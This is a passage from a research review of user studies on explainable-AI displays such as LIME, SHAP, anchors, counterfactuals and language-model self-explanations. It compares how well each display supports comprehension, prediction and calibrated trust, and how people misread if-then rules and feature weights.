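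### One loan model, six displays

Kaufman and colleagues recruited people through Prolific and kept 818 after quality checks. Of these, 438 took part in the comparison of the six displays, about 73 per display, and the other 380 in follow-up experiments. About three-quarters of the 818 were beginners in machine learning or had no familiarity with it.

The model, a set of boosted decision trees, recommended whether to give an applicant a loan based on age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. In the census data used to build it, 31% of men and 11% of women qualified for a loan. The researchers trained the model without a fairness constraint, and it widened the gap, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data.

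Everyone saw the same seven cases. Three involved a man, three a woman, and the last involved a man and a woman who differed only in sex, one of whom got the loan.

Four of the displays showed weights. LIME's was a bar chart, with the model's predicted probabilities and a table of the applicant's details. Two came from SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide a prediction among the features. SHAP's waterfall plot stacks the features' contributions one after another, from a base value to the final prediction, and its force plot shows them in a single bar. ELI5, a software package, lists contributions in a colored table.

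The other two displays gave no weights. Ceteris-Paribus profiles are graphs, one per feature, that show how the model's output would change if only that feature changed. The anchor display gave a rule, its precision, and examples of applicants who did and didn't meet the rule.

### Comprehension scores

For each case, people answered three questions about the model:

- Will it approve the loan for this person?
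- Which feature has the most predictive power for this decision?
- Which factors are pushing it toward "yes" or "no"?

The comprehension score is the number of correct answers over all the cases. People also answered questions about whether the model was biased and how much they trusted it.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
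| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-Paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The choice of display significantly affected all three measures and the scores on each of the three comprehension questions. Kaufman and colleagues report average scores by question only for LIME: 7.73 for the decision, 5.70 for the strongest feature and 27.8 for direction. The decision score can exceed seven, presumably because the last case showed two applicants. If so, people with LIME got 97% of the decisions and 71% of the strongest features right.

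The direction question allowed several answers per applicant, so it supplied two-thirds of LIME's total. It probably also explains most of LIME's 18.2-point lead over anchors. If people with anchors had guessed at the other two questions, getting half the decisions and a fifth of the strongest features right, LIME would have led by 3.7 points on decisions and 4.1 on strongest features, leaving more than 10 points for direction. They probably did better than guessing on decisions, because their display indicated the model's output, so direction probably accounts for even more of the lead.

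### Questions a rule can't answer

Someone who has only an anchor lacks the information to answer much of this test. In the earlier lending example, the weights show that the lack of a past default mattered most and that age counted against the applicant. A reader who sees only the anchor, "no past default and income above $48,000", can reasonably guess that both conditions favored "repays", but can't tell which mattered more or whether anything pushed the other way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, treats anchors as a borderline case because their rules don't assign a number to each feature.

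Ceteris-Paribus profiles came second to last, scoring almost as low as anchors, although they are very useful for predicting the model's output when one feature changes. If only an applicant's age changes, a reader can find the new age on the graph and read off the output. But to name the strongest feature, people had to compare how far each graph rose and fell, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs aren't designed to show importance. The comprehension score is therefore a poor guide to simulatability.

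One of the follow-up experiments supports this reading. The researchers added each feature's contribution to the same graphs as a number that appeared on mouseover, and comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations. People did better when the display showed the information they were asked about. Numbers beside an anchor's conditions would probably help in the same way, but the researchers didn't test this.

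Each case came with the model's recommendation, so people could already see the output that the decision question was about. Hase and Bansal had tested people on different cases to avoid this.

### LIME's layout with SHAP's numbers

Kaufman and colleagues wanted to compare visual designs, so they gave every display the same feature contributions in the same order for a given applicant, using SHAP's order as the default. The study therefore tested LIME's layout, not its method of calculating weights. Because the display labeled LIME didn't show LIME's own weights, any errors in LIME's approximation of the model couldn't mislead people.

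It also means LIME's small lead over the SHAP plots isn't evidence that LIME's weights are better than SHAP's. The lead may not even be reliable evidence about layout. *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 546 people on explanations of predicted house prices. They did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots on questions about the size, direction and combined effect of contributions, and seemed to do worse with force plots.

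In the Kaufman study, the four displays with weights averaged 39.0, far above the 23.5 average for the two without. This difference concerns what each display shows about the applicant on the screen.

### Predicting new loan decisions

LIME had no such lead in the earlier experiments reported in Meza Martínez's *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023). Meza Martínez trained a neural network on German loan applications and redesigned the displays for several explanation methods over a series of online tests. Each participant studied the model's predictions with one type of explanation, then predicted its decisions on other applications.

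| Average prediction score | Anchors | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round (235 people) | 4.31 | 3.88 | 3.52 |
| Third round (252 people) | 5.73 | 5.90 | 5.54 |

Both rounds also included a fourth group, which received counterfactual explanations. In the second round, the only significant difference was between anchors and SHAP. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gap between anchors and LIME was about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In the third round, no difference was significant.

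Meza Martínez suspected that people with anchors did well in the second round because they could see where each rule applied, and so drew the third round's applications from a single cluster of similar cases. The anchors' lead disappeared, which fits the argument about unclear coverage, since unclear coverage should matter little when the new cases resemble the explained ones. But this isn't a clean test, because Meza Martínez also changed the displays between the rounds, for example by showing seven features instead of five for LIME and SHAP.

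These experiments used a different model and different displays, so they don't contradict Kaufman and colleagues. But they suggest that people can score 18 points higher on comprehension with one type of explanation than with another and still be no better at predicting the model's behavior.

### Information that people want and rules leave out

The comprehension scores still count against anchors in one respect, because it is natural to ask about the size and direction of a feature's effect. Someone refused a loan may care more about these than about predicting decisions on other people's loans. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that explains loan scores and was designed to handle questions about which factor mattered most and whether the applicant's number of loans helped or hurt. The design shows that such questions were expected, but it isn't evidence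 of how often people ask them.

There is also a little evidence from users. In Meza Martínez's second round, several people with LIME or SHAP wanted to see every feature that influenced the decision, not just the top five. In a later laboratory experiment, 19 people used all the displays and rated their usefulness, giving SHAP an average of 7.08, LIME 6.50 and anchors 5.08. The differences between pairs of displays weren't significant in this small group.

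Leaving out size and direction can also hide discrimination. Suppose the lender's model subtracted 0.05 from every woman's probability of repayment. A full list of weights for a female applicant would include that −0.05. The anchor could leave out sex and be just as precise, because the penalty would rarely be large enough to change the prediction. Women close to the 0.5 cutoff would still lose loans because of it. A rule can expose discrimination very plainly when sex is one of its conditions, but a rule that leaves out sex doesn't show that the model ignores it.

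Feature weights have their own dangers, which a comprehension score of this kind can't detect. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) is about people who understand an explanation and then read into it things it doesn't specify. Someone could get full marks on Kaufman and colleagues' comprehension test and still not realize that each explanation is local, a mistake one of Delaunay's participants made.

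### Better understanding and lower trust

People who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.28). Perceived bias seems to account for this link. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.63 fewer points of trust for each point of comprehension. After the researchers accounted for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant relation to trust.

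Those figures describe differences between people and don't accurately predict differences between displays. LIME scored 18.2 points higher than anchors on comprehension, so based on those figures it should have had about 11 points less trust through perceived bias, but the actual difference was 3.7 points. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the participants themselves. For example, attentive people may answer more questions correctly and also be more likely to notice that the model uses sex.

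Kaufman and colleagues tested cause and effect in three follow-up experiments, including the one in which they added numbers to the graphs. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers to the graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complex display instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

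The fairer model had to approve men and women at nearly equal rates, and do the same for older and younger people. It was slightly less accurate than the original (79.0% against 81.4%). People trusted it more, although they understood both models about equally well, so understanding a model doesn't always reduce trust. In the last experiment, both groups saw the biased model. One group's display had extra graphs that appeared when they hovered the mouse, while the other's had fewer elements and no axes. People with the busier display noticed less bias and trusted the model more.

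Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below .001 for all the effects on perceived bias and trust, but these are probably too low. With about 75 people per group and one total score per person, an effect of 0.22 would give a p-value of roughly .17. The researchers probably treated each person's answers to the seven cases as independent. The effects of the added numbers on comprehension and of the fairer model on trust are large enough to remain significant without that assumption, but the effects of display design on perceived bias and trust may not be.

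Self-interest was more strongly associated with trust than any of these changes were. People's trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought the model would lend to them, or would be right to refuse them. They also saw less bias in those cases.

The biased model approved men about 17 times as often as women, so people who noticed this had good reason to trust it less and not want it deciding other people's loans. But the trust score also covered whether the model was accurate and whether computers can be trusted with human decisions, and noticing unfairness is a weaker reason to change one's mind about those.

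Higher trust can be a sign that an explanation has failed. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. All 83 participants saw some candidates and the model's predictions. Some also saw accurate but unhelpful details, such as the model's overall accuracy, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. People who saw all the extra details agreed with the model on 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than people who saw no extra details. Nobody worked out that the model used only race and gender.

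## Other prediction tests: word weights, value ranges and language models' own explanations

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 people try inputs of their own, which the experiments described so far didn't allow. Participants tried to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier became less confident in its prediction, and they saw the new output after each edit. Weights that applied to every review helped them do this, but LIME's weights didn't. No kind of weights reliably helped them guess the classifier's output for a review they hadn't yet edited.

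### Editing hotel reviews

The classifiers labeled reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't reliably predict a classifier's label by judging the review themselves. One classifier was a logistic regression that gave each word a fixed weight and was right 88% of the time. The other was BERT, a neural network in which a word's effect depends on the words around it, and it was right 90% of the time.

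Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, so people had less to remember than in Hase and Bansal's forward test. For each review, people guessed the classifier's output, then saw it and had three minutes to edit the text, trying to lower the classifier's confidence and, if possible, reverse its prediction. They had to keep the reviewer's experience of the hotel the same. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but couldn't add that the staff were unfriendly.

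During training, highlights showed how much each word counted toward the prediction. In the test, the highlights disappeared, but people still saw how each edit changed the output. Each classifier had a control group that never saw highlights. For logistic regression, a second group saw the model's actual weights. Four more groups worked on BERT with different explanations:

- LIME weights.
- Integrated gradients, a method that tracks how the network's output changes as the input moves gradually from a neutral starting point to the full review.
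- Weights from a linear imitator. Arora and colleagues fitted a linear model to BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them.
- The imitator's weights, plus a list of the 20 words that counted most toward each label.

The table shows how often people guessed the output correctly, how far, in percentage points, they lowered the classifier's confidence, and how many predictions they reversed.

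| Classifier and explanation | Correct guesses | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test | Reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression, own weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
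| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word list | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

For logistic regression, the weights helped a great deal while people could see them. In training, people with weights reversed 36.7% of predictions, compared with 8.2% in the control group. Most of this advantage disappeared in the test, when the highlights were removed. There, people who had trained with weights lowered the classifier's confidence by about three points more than the control group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant, but their 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, so the evidence is borderline.

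For BERT, LIME helped in neither phase, and integrated gradients helped only during training. The imitator's weights improved test performance by an estimated 5.0 points, but the interval just includes zero (−0.7 to 10.7). With the word list added, the gain was 14.3 points and clearly significant. Part of that gain probably came from the list, which gave participants words to insert as well as remove.

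The comparison between LIME and the imitator without the word list is especially useful because both groups saw highlighted words for the same classifier. Their estimated effects in the test differ by 7.9 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, judging by the published intervals. The first word people replaced was among the most strongly highlighted fifth 67% of the time in the LIME group, compared with 47% for people with the imitator's weights. But editing the words LIME highlighted lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the words the imitator highlighted.

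One plausible reason is that LIME calculates new weights for each review, so a word's weight in one review may be a poor guide to its effect in another. The imitator gives a word the same weight everywhere, and people can learn it by seeing the word several times. This fits the argument that weights with unclear coverage mislead people. But LIME's weights may just have been less accurate, because LIME fits its formula to altered copies of a single review, while the imitator drew on thousands of reviews.

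Guessing the output was hard for everyone. The results don't rule out modest gains of up to about 5 points with LIME and 9 points with the imitator's weights. The scores also include people's guesses on the first reviews, before they had seen any explanations, which would dilute any benefit that grew with practice. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn that a few words matter without understanding how all the words combine. Knowing one influential word can help someone edit a review, but guessing the output requires weighing the whole review.

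An anchor would avoid that sum, although it would apply to few reviews. It would be less suited to editing: given the rule "if the review contains 'my' and 'family', the model predicts 'fake'", an editor would know which words to remove but not whether removing them would reverse the prediction. Arora and colleagues didn't test rules, so their study can't show which form is better for either task.

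People score much higher when they see an explanation of the item whose output they must predict. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, asked three workers per example to reproduce the outputs of text classifiers. With LIME, the workers matched 87% of outputs on one dataset and 90% on another. With similar training examples as explanations, they matched 90% and 92%. These scores are weak evidence that LIME helps people predict new cases. Hase and Bansal deliberately avoided this design.

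### How a range of values differs from an anchor

Two other studies tested counterfactual explanations that use ranges of values, which look a lot like rules. Most counterfactuals give a single point that would change the prediction, such as an income of exactly $854. Interval or region counterfactuals give a range for each feature instead.

Suppose the lender's model predicts "defaults" for an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $25,000. An anchor might be "if income is below $35,000 and debt is above $20,000, the model predicts 'defaults'." A region might be "if income were between $50,000 and $60,000 and debt between $5,000 and $12,000, with everything else the same, the model would predict 'repays'."

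A reader can use either explanation only when a new case meets all of its conditions. The anchor covers cases that share certain features with the explained applicant and get the same prediction, while the region covers cases that differ from the applicant and get the other prediction. Only the region could help with someone who earns $55,000 and owes $8,000, and only the anchor could help with someone who earns $20,000 and owes $40,000.

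An anchor limits only the features it mentions, whereas a region limits every feature. But some region methods guarantee that the model gives the stated prediction everywhere inside the region, while an anchor allows a few exceptions.

### Regions against single points

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared regions of feature values with single points. Their 252 participants, recruited through Prolific, saw applications that a loan model had rejected. The model's four features were the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and its term. Each person saw either points or regions, in a table, in sentences or on number lines. The method used to generate the regions guarantees approval for any application inside them.

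Participants answered four questions of each of three types:

- Which of three changes is most likely to get this application approved?
- Given the explanation of a rejected application, will the model approve this new one?
- Which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, would most likely lead to rejection?

People with regions got an average of 9.24 of the 12 questions right, compared with 5.46 for people with points. They did better on all three types of question, including predicting the outcome of new applications. VanNostrand and colleagues measured confidence by how often people chose "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely" on the four prediction questions. People did so an average of 2.17 times with regions and 1.31 times with points. The confidence gap appeared with tables and sentences but not with number lines.

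Participants' comments help explain the difference in accuracy. Of the 127 people with regions, 59 described checking whether an application's values fell inside the ranges, which didn't require them to judge closeness. Of the 125 with points, 45 described judging how close an application was to the point, which is unreliable because a nearby application can still be rejected and a distant one approved. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the same difficulty with LIME.

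The study is therefore encouraging for anchors, but the comparison favored regions. A single point gives the outcome for only one application, so it covers hardly any new cases. VanNostrand and colleagues also created the answer options by changing applications to fit the explanation and then adjusting some of the values. Many of the options probably lay in or near the region, where its limits were most useful. With randomly chosen applications, people would more often have found that the region didn't apply.

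The explanation also stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember the limits. Because the study had no group without explanations, it can't show how much either kind improved on what people could have guessed. A list of feature weights would have been harder to beat, because it at least suggests a direction for cases outside the region.

### Ranges against feature weights

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, included feature weights among the explanations they tested. They recruited 236 people through Mechanical Turk to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, although the paper's abstract describes a within-subjects design, in which each person would try every explanation. The groups received no explanation, SHAP weights, single-point counterfactuals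 or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the model's price estimate by 50,000 euros.

The experiment had three parts:

1. In 20 trials, people saw a house, the model's price and any explanation, then estimated the true price.
2. In 20 trials, they saw only the house and estimated both the true price and the model's price. Afterward, they saw both prices and any explanation.
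3. In 30 trials, they chose whether to use the model's estimate or their own. In half of these trials, three of the house's features were hidden.

The second part tests simulatability on new cases, with explanations as feedback. The groups did not differ significantly in how closely they predicted the model's price or estimated the true price.

Intervals did have an advantage in the first part, where people saw the model's price. Compared with people who had no explanation, the interval group's errors were smaller by 0.164 on a standardized scale (p < .05), the single-point group's by 0.123 (p = .079) and the SHAP group's by 0.097 (p = .163). Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals were clearly superior, but they also report no significant differences between the types of explanation. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison with no explanation, so intervals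 led SHAP by only about one standard error and single points by less.

People could have made smaller errors in the first part just by staying closer to the model's price, without understanding the model. The interval group did rely on the model more in the third part, choosing its estimate significantly more often than people without explanations when all ten features were visible. This difference disappeared when some features were hidden. Röber and colleagues used these choices to measure trust and didn't ask people how confident they were in their predictions, so the results aren't comparable with the confidence scores in the loan study.

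Even if intervals had clearly won in the second part, that would have been only indirect evidence for anchors, because the intervals described houses with lower predicted prices, not houses like the one on the screen. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether anchors or other if-then rules help people predict unseen cases better than LIME or SHAP. Neither Delaunay nor Kaufman and colleagues tested this, and the most recent direct comparison appears to be Meza Martínez's from 2023, which was inconclusive.

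### Language models' own explanations

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary prose, and researchers have adapted Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test to find out whether these explanations help people predict its other answers. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The explanation works much like a rule because it indicates which other cases it covers.

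Chen and colleagues used language models to write new questions related to each explanation. People then inferred the model's answer from the explanation or marked the question as unanswerable from it. Precision was the share of inferred answers that matched the model's actual answers, similar to human precision in the 2018 study. Generality measured how varied the answerable questions were. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 80% for explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012).

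Those scores don't show how well people would have done without the explanations. Hong and Roth compared 28 people's predictions with and without GPT-4's explanations. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with the explanations, while average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Most of the latest tests use language models as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly from tabular data. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

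(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The result was between 11% and 37%, depending on which model gave the explanations. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such benefit when they tested two models' explanations of their own mistakes and odd behavior on open-ended prompts. They suggest that the different tasks may explain the different results.

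*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tests whether a language model predicts another model's answers better when given that model's own explanations or feature weights put into words. Naming the most influential word in a passage changed accuracy by −1.1 to +0.6 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and showing the other model's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24. This supports Hase and Bansal's suspicion that single words are the wrong unit for explaining text models. But none of these studies tested if-then rules, and gains for a language model may not carry over to people.

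## How people misapply rules and weights, and how confident they are when wrong

When Hong and Roth showed people GPT-4's explanations, confidence rose much more than accuracy. Rules and feature weights can have the same effect, because people misapply them in several ways and often don't notice. In the lending example, someone might use the 44-year-old's weights to judge a 20-year-old who has never had a job, for whom the formula may be far off. If an applicant fails the rule "no past default and income above $48,000", people might expect the model to predict "defaults", although the rule only covers applicants who meet it. They might also think income influences the model more than age does, but the rule doesn't establish that.

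Few experiments have tested whether people using anchors or LIME lists make these mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from studies of similar explanations or from the psychology of reasoning, so applying it to anchors and LIME is partly guesswork.

### Using weights where they don't hold

The most direct evidence about LIME comes from the 2018 study, where its perceived coverage was high and students given weights answered many questions incorrectly. Xuan and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik and others, in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from the feature weights for single predictions.

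*ExSum* (2022) illustrates how badly such a conclusion can fail with a hypothetical reader who sees the weight of the word "memorable" in one text and generalizes from it to other words. The resulting claim applies to 1.6% of the words in a collection of texts, and it is right about only 3.1% of those. To be right 90% of the time, it would have to allow any weight from −0.01 to 1, so the reader would learn little more than that these words rarely count against the prediction. These figures were calculated from a model's weights, not from a test of readers, so they don't measure how often people make this mistake.

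Anchors make this mistake easier to avoid because a reader can check whether a new case meets the rule's conditions. It is harder to tell what people conclude when the case doesn't meet them.

### Expecting the opposite when a rule fails

A condition is sufficient for a prediction if the model makes that prediction whenever the condition holds. It is necessary if the model never makes the prediction without it. An anchor's conditions are sufficient, or nearly so, but they may not be necessary.

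The "bittersweet" item from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test illustrates this difference. The original review was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." The edit removed the anchor's only word, so the rule gave no information about the new sentence.

The model's rating changed from positive to negative. A reader who mistook "bittersweet" for a necessary condition would have predicted this correctly, but for a bad reason. The edit changed three words, so removing "rich" or adding "devoid" may have reversed the rating.

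LIME's explanation pointed to the wrong prediction. The edit replaced three of the explanation's five words, but all five had tiny weights (under 0.04) compared with the baseline of 0.91. Without the three replaced words, the sum can't fall below 0.83, which suggests a confident "positive".

After seeing explanations, people got only 7 of 13 answers right, about chance level, and no explanation method improved on their answers from before. Hase and Bansal don't say how many people shown the anchor expected the opposite rating. They conclude that better methods will need to distinguish sufficient from necessary factors. Their Decision Boundary method partly did this by showing another edited version that the model rated as negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." Both negative versions lack "bittersweet" and "rich", which is a useful hint, but Hase and Bansal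 thought it was hard to tell whether the two were alike in the ways that affected the rating.

Psychologists have studied the same confusion with simple if-then statements, such as "if a card has a T on it, then it also has a 7." *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* gives approximate figures from earlier research for how many people draw each of four inferences from such statements. The middle column applies each inference to the lender's rule.

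| Inference from "if A, then B" | With the lender's rule | Valid? | People who draw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, so B | The applicant meets both conditions, so the model predicts "repays" | Yes | About 100% |
| Not A, so not B | The applicant fails a condition, so the model predicts "defaults" | No | 55% |
| B, so A | The model predicts "repays", so the applicant meets both conditions | No | 75% |
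| Not B, so not A | The model predicts "defaults", so the applicant fails a condition | Yes | 60% |

More than half of the people in that research made the mistake in the second row. The figures don't directly apply to anchors, because those people were reasoning about abstract statements, not a model's behavior. The 2018 students evidently avoided this inference, since they made no mistakes with one income anchor, but they had studied machine learning and could answer "I don't know".

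Reading "if" as "only if" is often sensible in conversation. Linguists call it conditional perfection, and their standard example is "If you mow the lawn, I will give you 5 dollars." Most listeners would assume they get nothing if they don't mow. Evcen, Bale and Barner tested in three experiments whether this reading depends on the question the speaker is answering and how much the speaker knows.

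An anchor is a rule that gives one sufficient condition for a prediction, but users may mistake it for a full list of the requirements. It completely answers a user who asks why one applicant got "repays", but a user who wants to know who gets "repays" may think no one else does. Users may also assume that software with access to the model would have shown any other route to the same prediction. Nobody appears to have tested whether the user's question or this assumption affects how people read anchors.

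People don't always read "if" as "only if", either. Liu and Barthel (2021), in *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, gave people short German scenarios containing either "wenn" ("if") or "nur wenn" ("only if"). Participants then completed a sentence about the outcome or, in a second experiment, judged whether the outcome was true. They didn't take either expression to mean "if and only if". So the mistake probably depends a good deal on wording and context, which designers of explanations can partly control.

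How often this mistake leads to wrong predictions depends on how common the rule's prediction is. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 meet the lender's rule, and the model predicts "repays" for 388 of them. Suppose it predicts "repays" for 800 applicants in total. Then 412 of the 600 who fail the rule also get "repays", and someone who expects "defaults" for all 600 will be wrong about 69% of them. If the model predicts "repays" for only 500 applicants in total, 112 of the 600 get it, and the same person will be wrong about only 19%. In the second case the inference is usually right, so people may never discover that it is faulty.

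### Reading in facts that the explanation left out

Xuan and colleagues tested whether people know what they cannot conclude from an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the UK through Prolific, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of a model that used seven health measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression for about half of the participants and a decision tree for the rest. Both are simple enough to explain exactly, so inaccurate explanations could not have caused the participants' mistakes.

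Everyone saw four types of explanation:

- Feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relied on each measurement overall. The bars didn't show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.
- A decision surface, which is a graph showing how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements changed.
- A counterfactual, which gave the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction.
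- The model itself, as an equation or a tree.

For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer". For example, after seeing the feature importance chart, people had to judge whether increasing certain measurements would raise the predicted risk, but the chart showed only how much each measurement influenced the prediction, not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

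| Explanation | Right about stated information | Right about unstated information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures come from the researchers' regression coefficients. Someone guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance on unstated information with every explanation except the counterfactual. They were evidently drawing conclusions rather than just guessing. For instance, after seeing a decision surface or a counterfactual, they tended to assume that the two measurements it mentioned were the most important ones.

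People's confidence, rated from 0 to 100, averaged 72 for stated information and 67 for unstated information, a small drop given how much worse their answers were. For stated information, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. For unstated information, people who were wrong were more confident, and the difference was significant for feature importance and for the model itself. The answer format may explain part of this reversal, since some people may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were unsure and not because they had spotted a gap. However, Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (1.95 times out of eight, compared with 1.88).

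Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. People did significantly better on unstated information with counterfactuals than with the other three, but they did not do significantly worse with feature importance or decision surfaces than with the model itself, which they found hardest to understand. People who understood more of the stated information also scored about the same on the unstated information as everyone else.

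The study didn't include anchors or LIME. Its feature importance chart resembles a list of weights but describes the whole model and has no plus or minus signs. LIME's signs would prevent the simplest form of the mistake about direction, though readers may still misjudge the effect of values outside a listed range. The decision tree was the closest thing to a rule, and people tended to take the measurement at the top as the most important. Readers of an anchor may similarly assume that its conditions name the most important features, or that features it omits have no influence, but the study didn't test either possibility.

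### Feeling informed and following wrong advice

People can reason wrongly from if-then statements without feeling less confident. In one experiment in *Illusory inferences in conditional expressions*, 79 volunteers solved problems about a hand of cards, some of which were likely to lead them to a false conclusion. They got 28% of these misleading problems right, compared with 76% of the control problems, but their average confidence was almost identical (3.6 and 3.5). These puzzles are more convoluted than an anchor, so they mainly show that people can't rely on how certain they feel to judge whether they have misread a conditional.

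van der Waa and colleagues found a similar gap with explanations of a fictional system that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. They wrote the explanations by hand. A rule might state that the temperature was below 10 degrees, so the system advised a lower dose, and that above 30 degrees it would have advised a normal one. Unlike an anchor, such a rule also describes when the advice would change. Other participants saw two similar past situations as examples, or no explanation.

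In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were clearly better at picking the factor, but not significantly better at predicting the advice. They still felt they understood the system better than people without explanations felt they did. Across all participants, the correlation between how well people felt they understood the system and how often they predicted correctly was essentially zero (−0.007).

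With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in prediction. The advice was also fairly intuitive, and people with no explanation already picked the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Afterward, most of those who had seen rules or examples said they were difficult to apply to new situations.

A second experiment, with 45 new participants, tested whether explanations persuade people to accept bad advice. The system was right two-thirds of the time, and its mistakes came from wrong thresholds. For example, people needed a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system raised the dose only above 31. Participants practiced with feedback on the correct dose, so they could have worked out where the system failed by comparing that feedback with the thresholds in the rules.

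People who saw rules followed the advice more often than people who saw no explanations (p = .049), as did people who saw examples (p < .001), but neither group made significantly more correct decisions. The researchers counted all the advice that people followed, right or wrong. But because there were only two possible doses, following more advice without making more correct decisions means following more wrong advice. The result for rules is fragile because it depended on leaving out one participant who had followed only a third of the advice. The difference between rules and examples wasn't significant (p = .068), so the study only weakly supports Delaunay's view that people trust rules less.

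Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples, so their results can't show whether weights would have been more or less persuasive. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, May 2025) tested both rules and weights by asking 288 people to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw an AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy (83%). Four more groups saw the same information plus an explanation: an anchor rule with its precision and coverage, SHAP weights, three similar applications, or three counterfactuals. Everyone practiced on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it.

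Cau and Spano had expected weights to produce the best decisions. But neither the gain with weights (p = .035) nor the gain with counterfactuals (p = .015) met the strict threshold of .01 they had set in advance. They report no comparable effect for anchors. As in the 2020 comparison of LIME and anchors, this contrast doesn't establish that weights are better than rules.

The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications in the main session. The table averages the published figures for how often people followed its recommendation.

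| AI's recommendation | AI's stated confidence | Applications | People who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 2 | 88% |
| Right | Low | 3 | 57% |
| Wrong | High | 2 | 79% |
| Wrong | Low | 1 | 72% |

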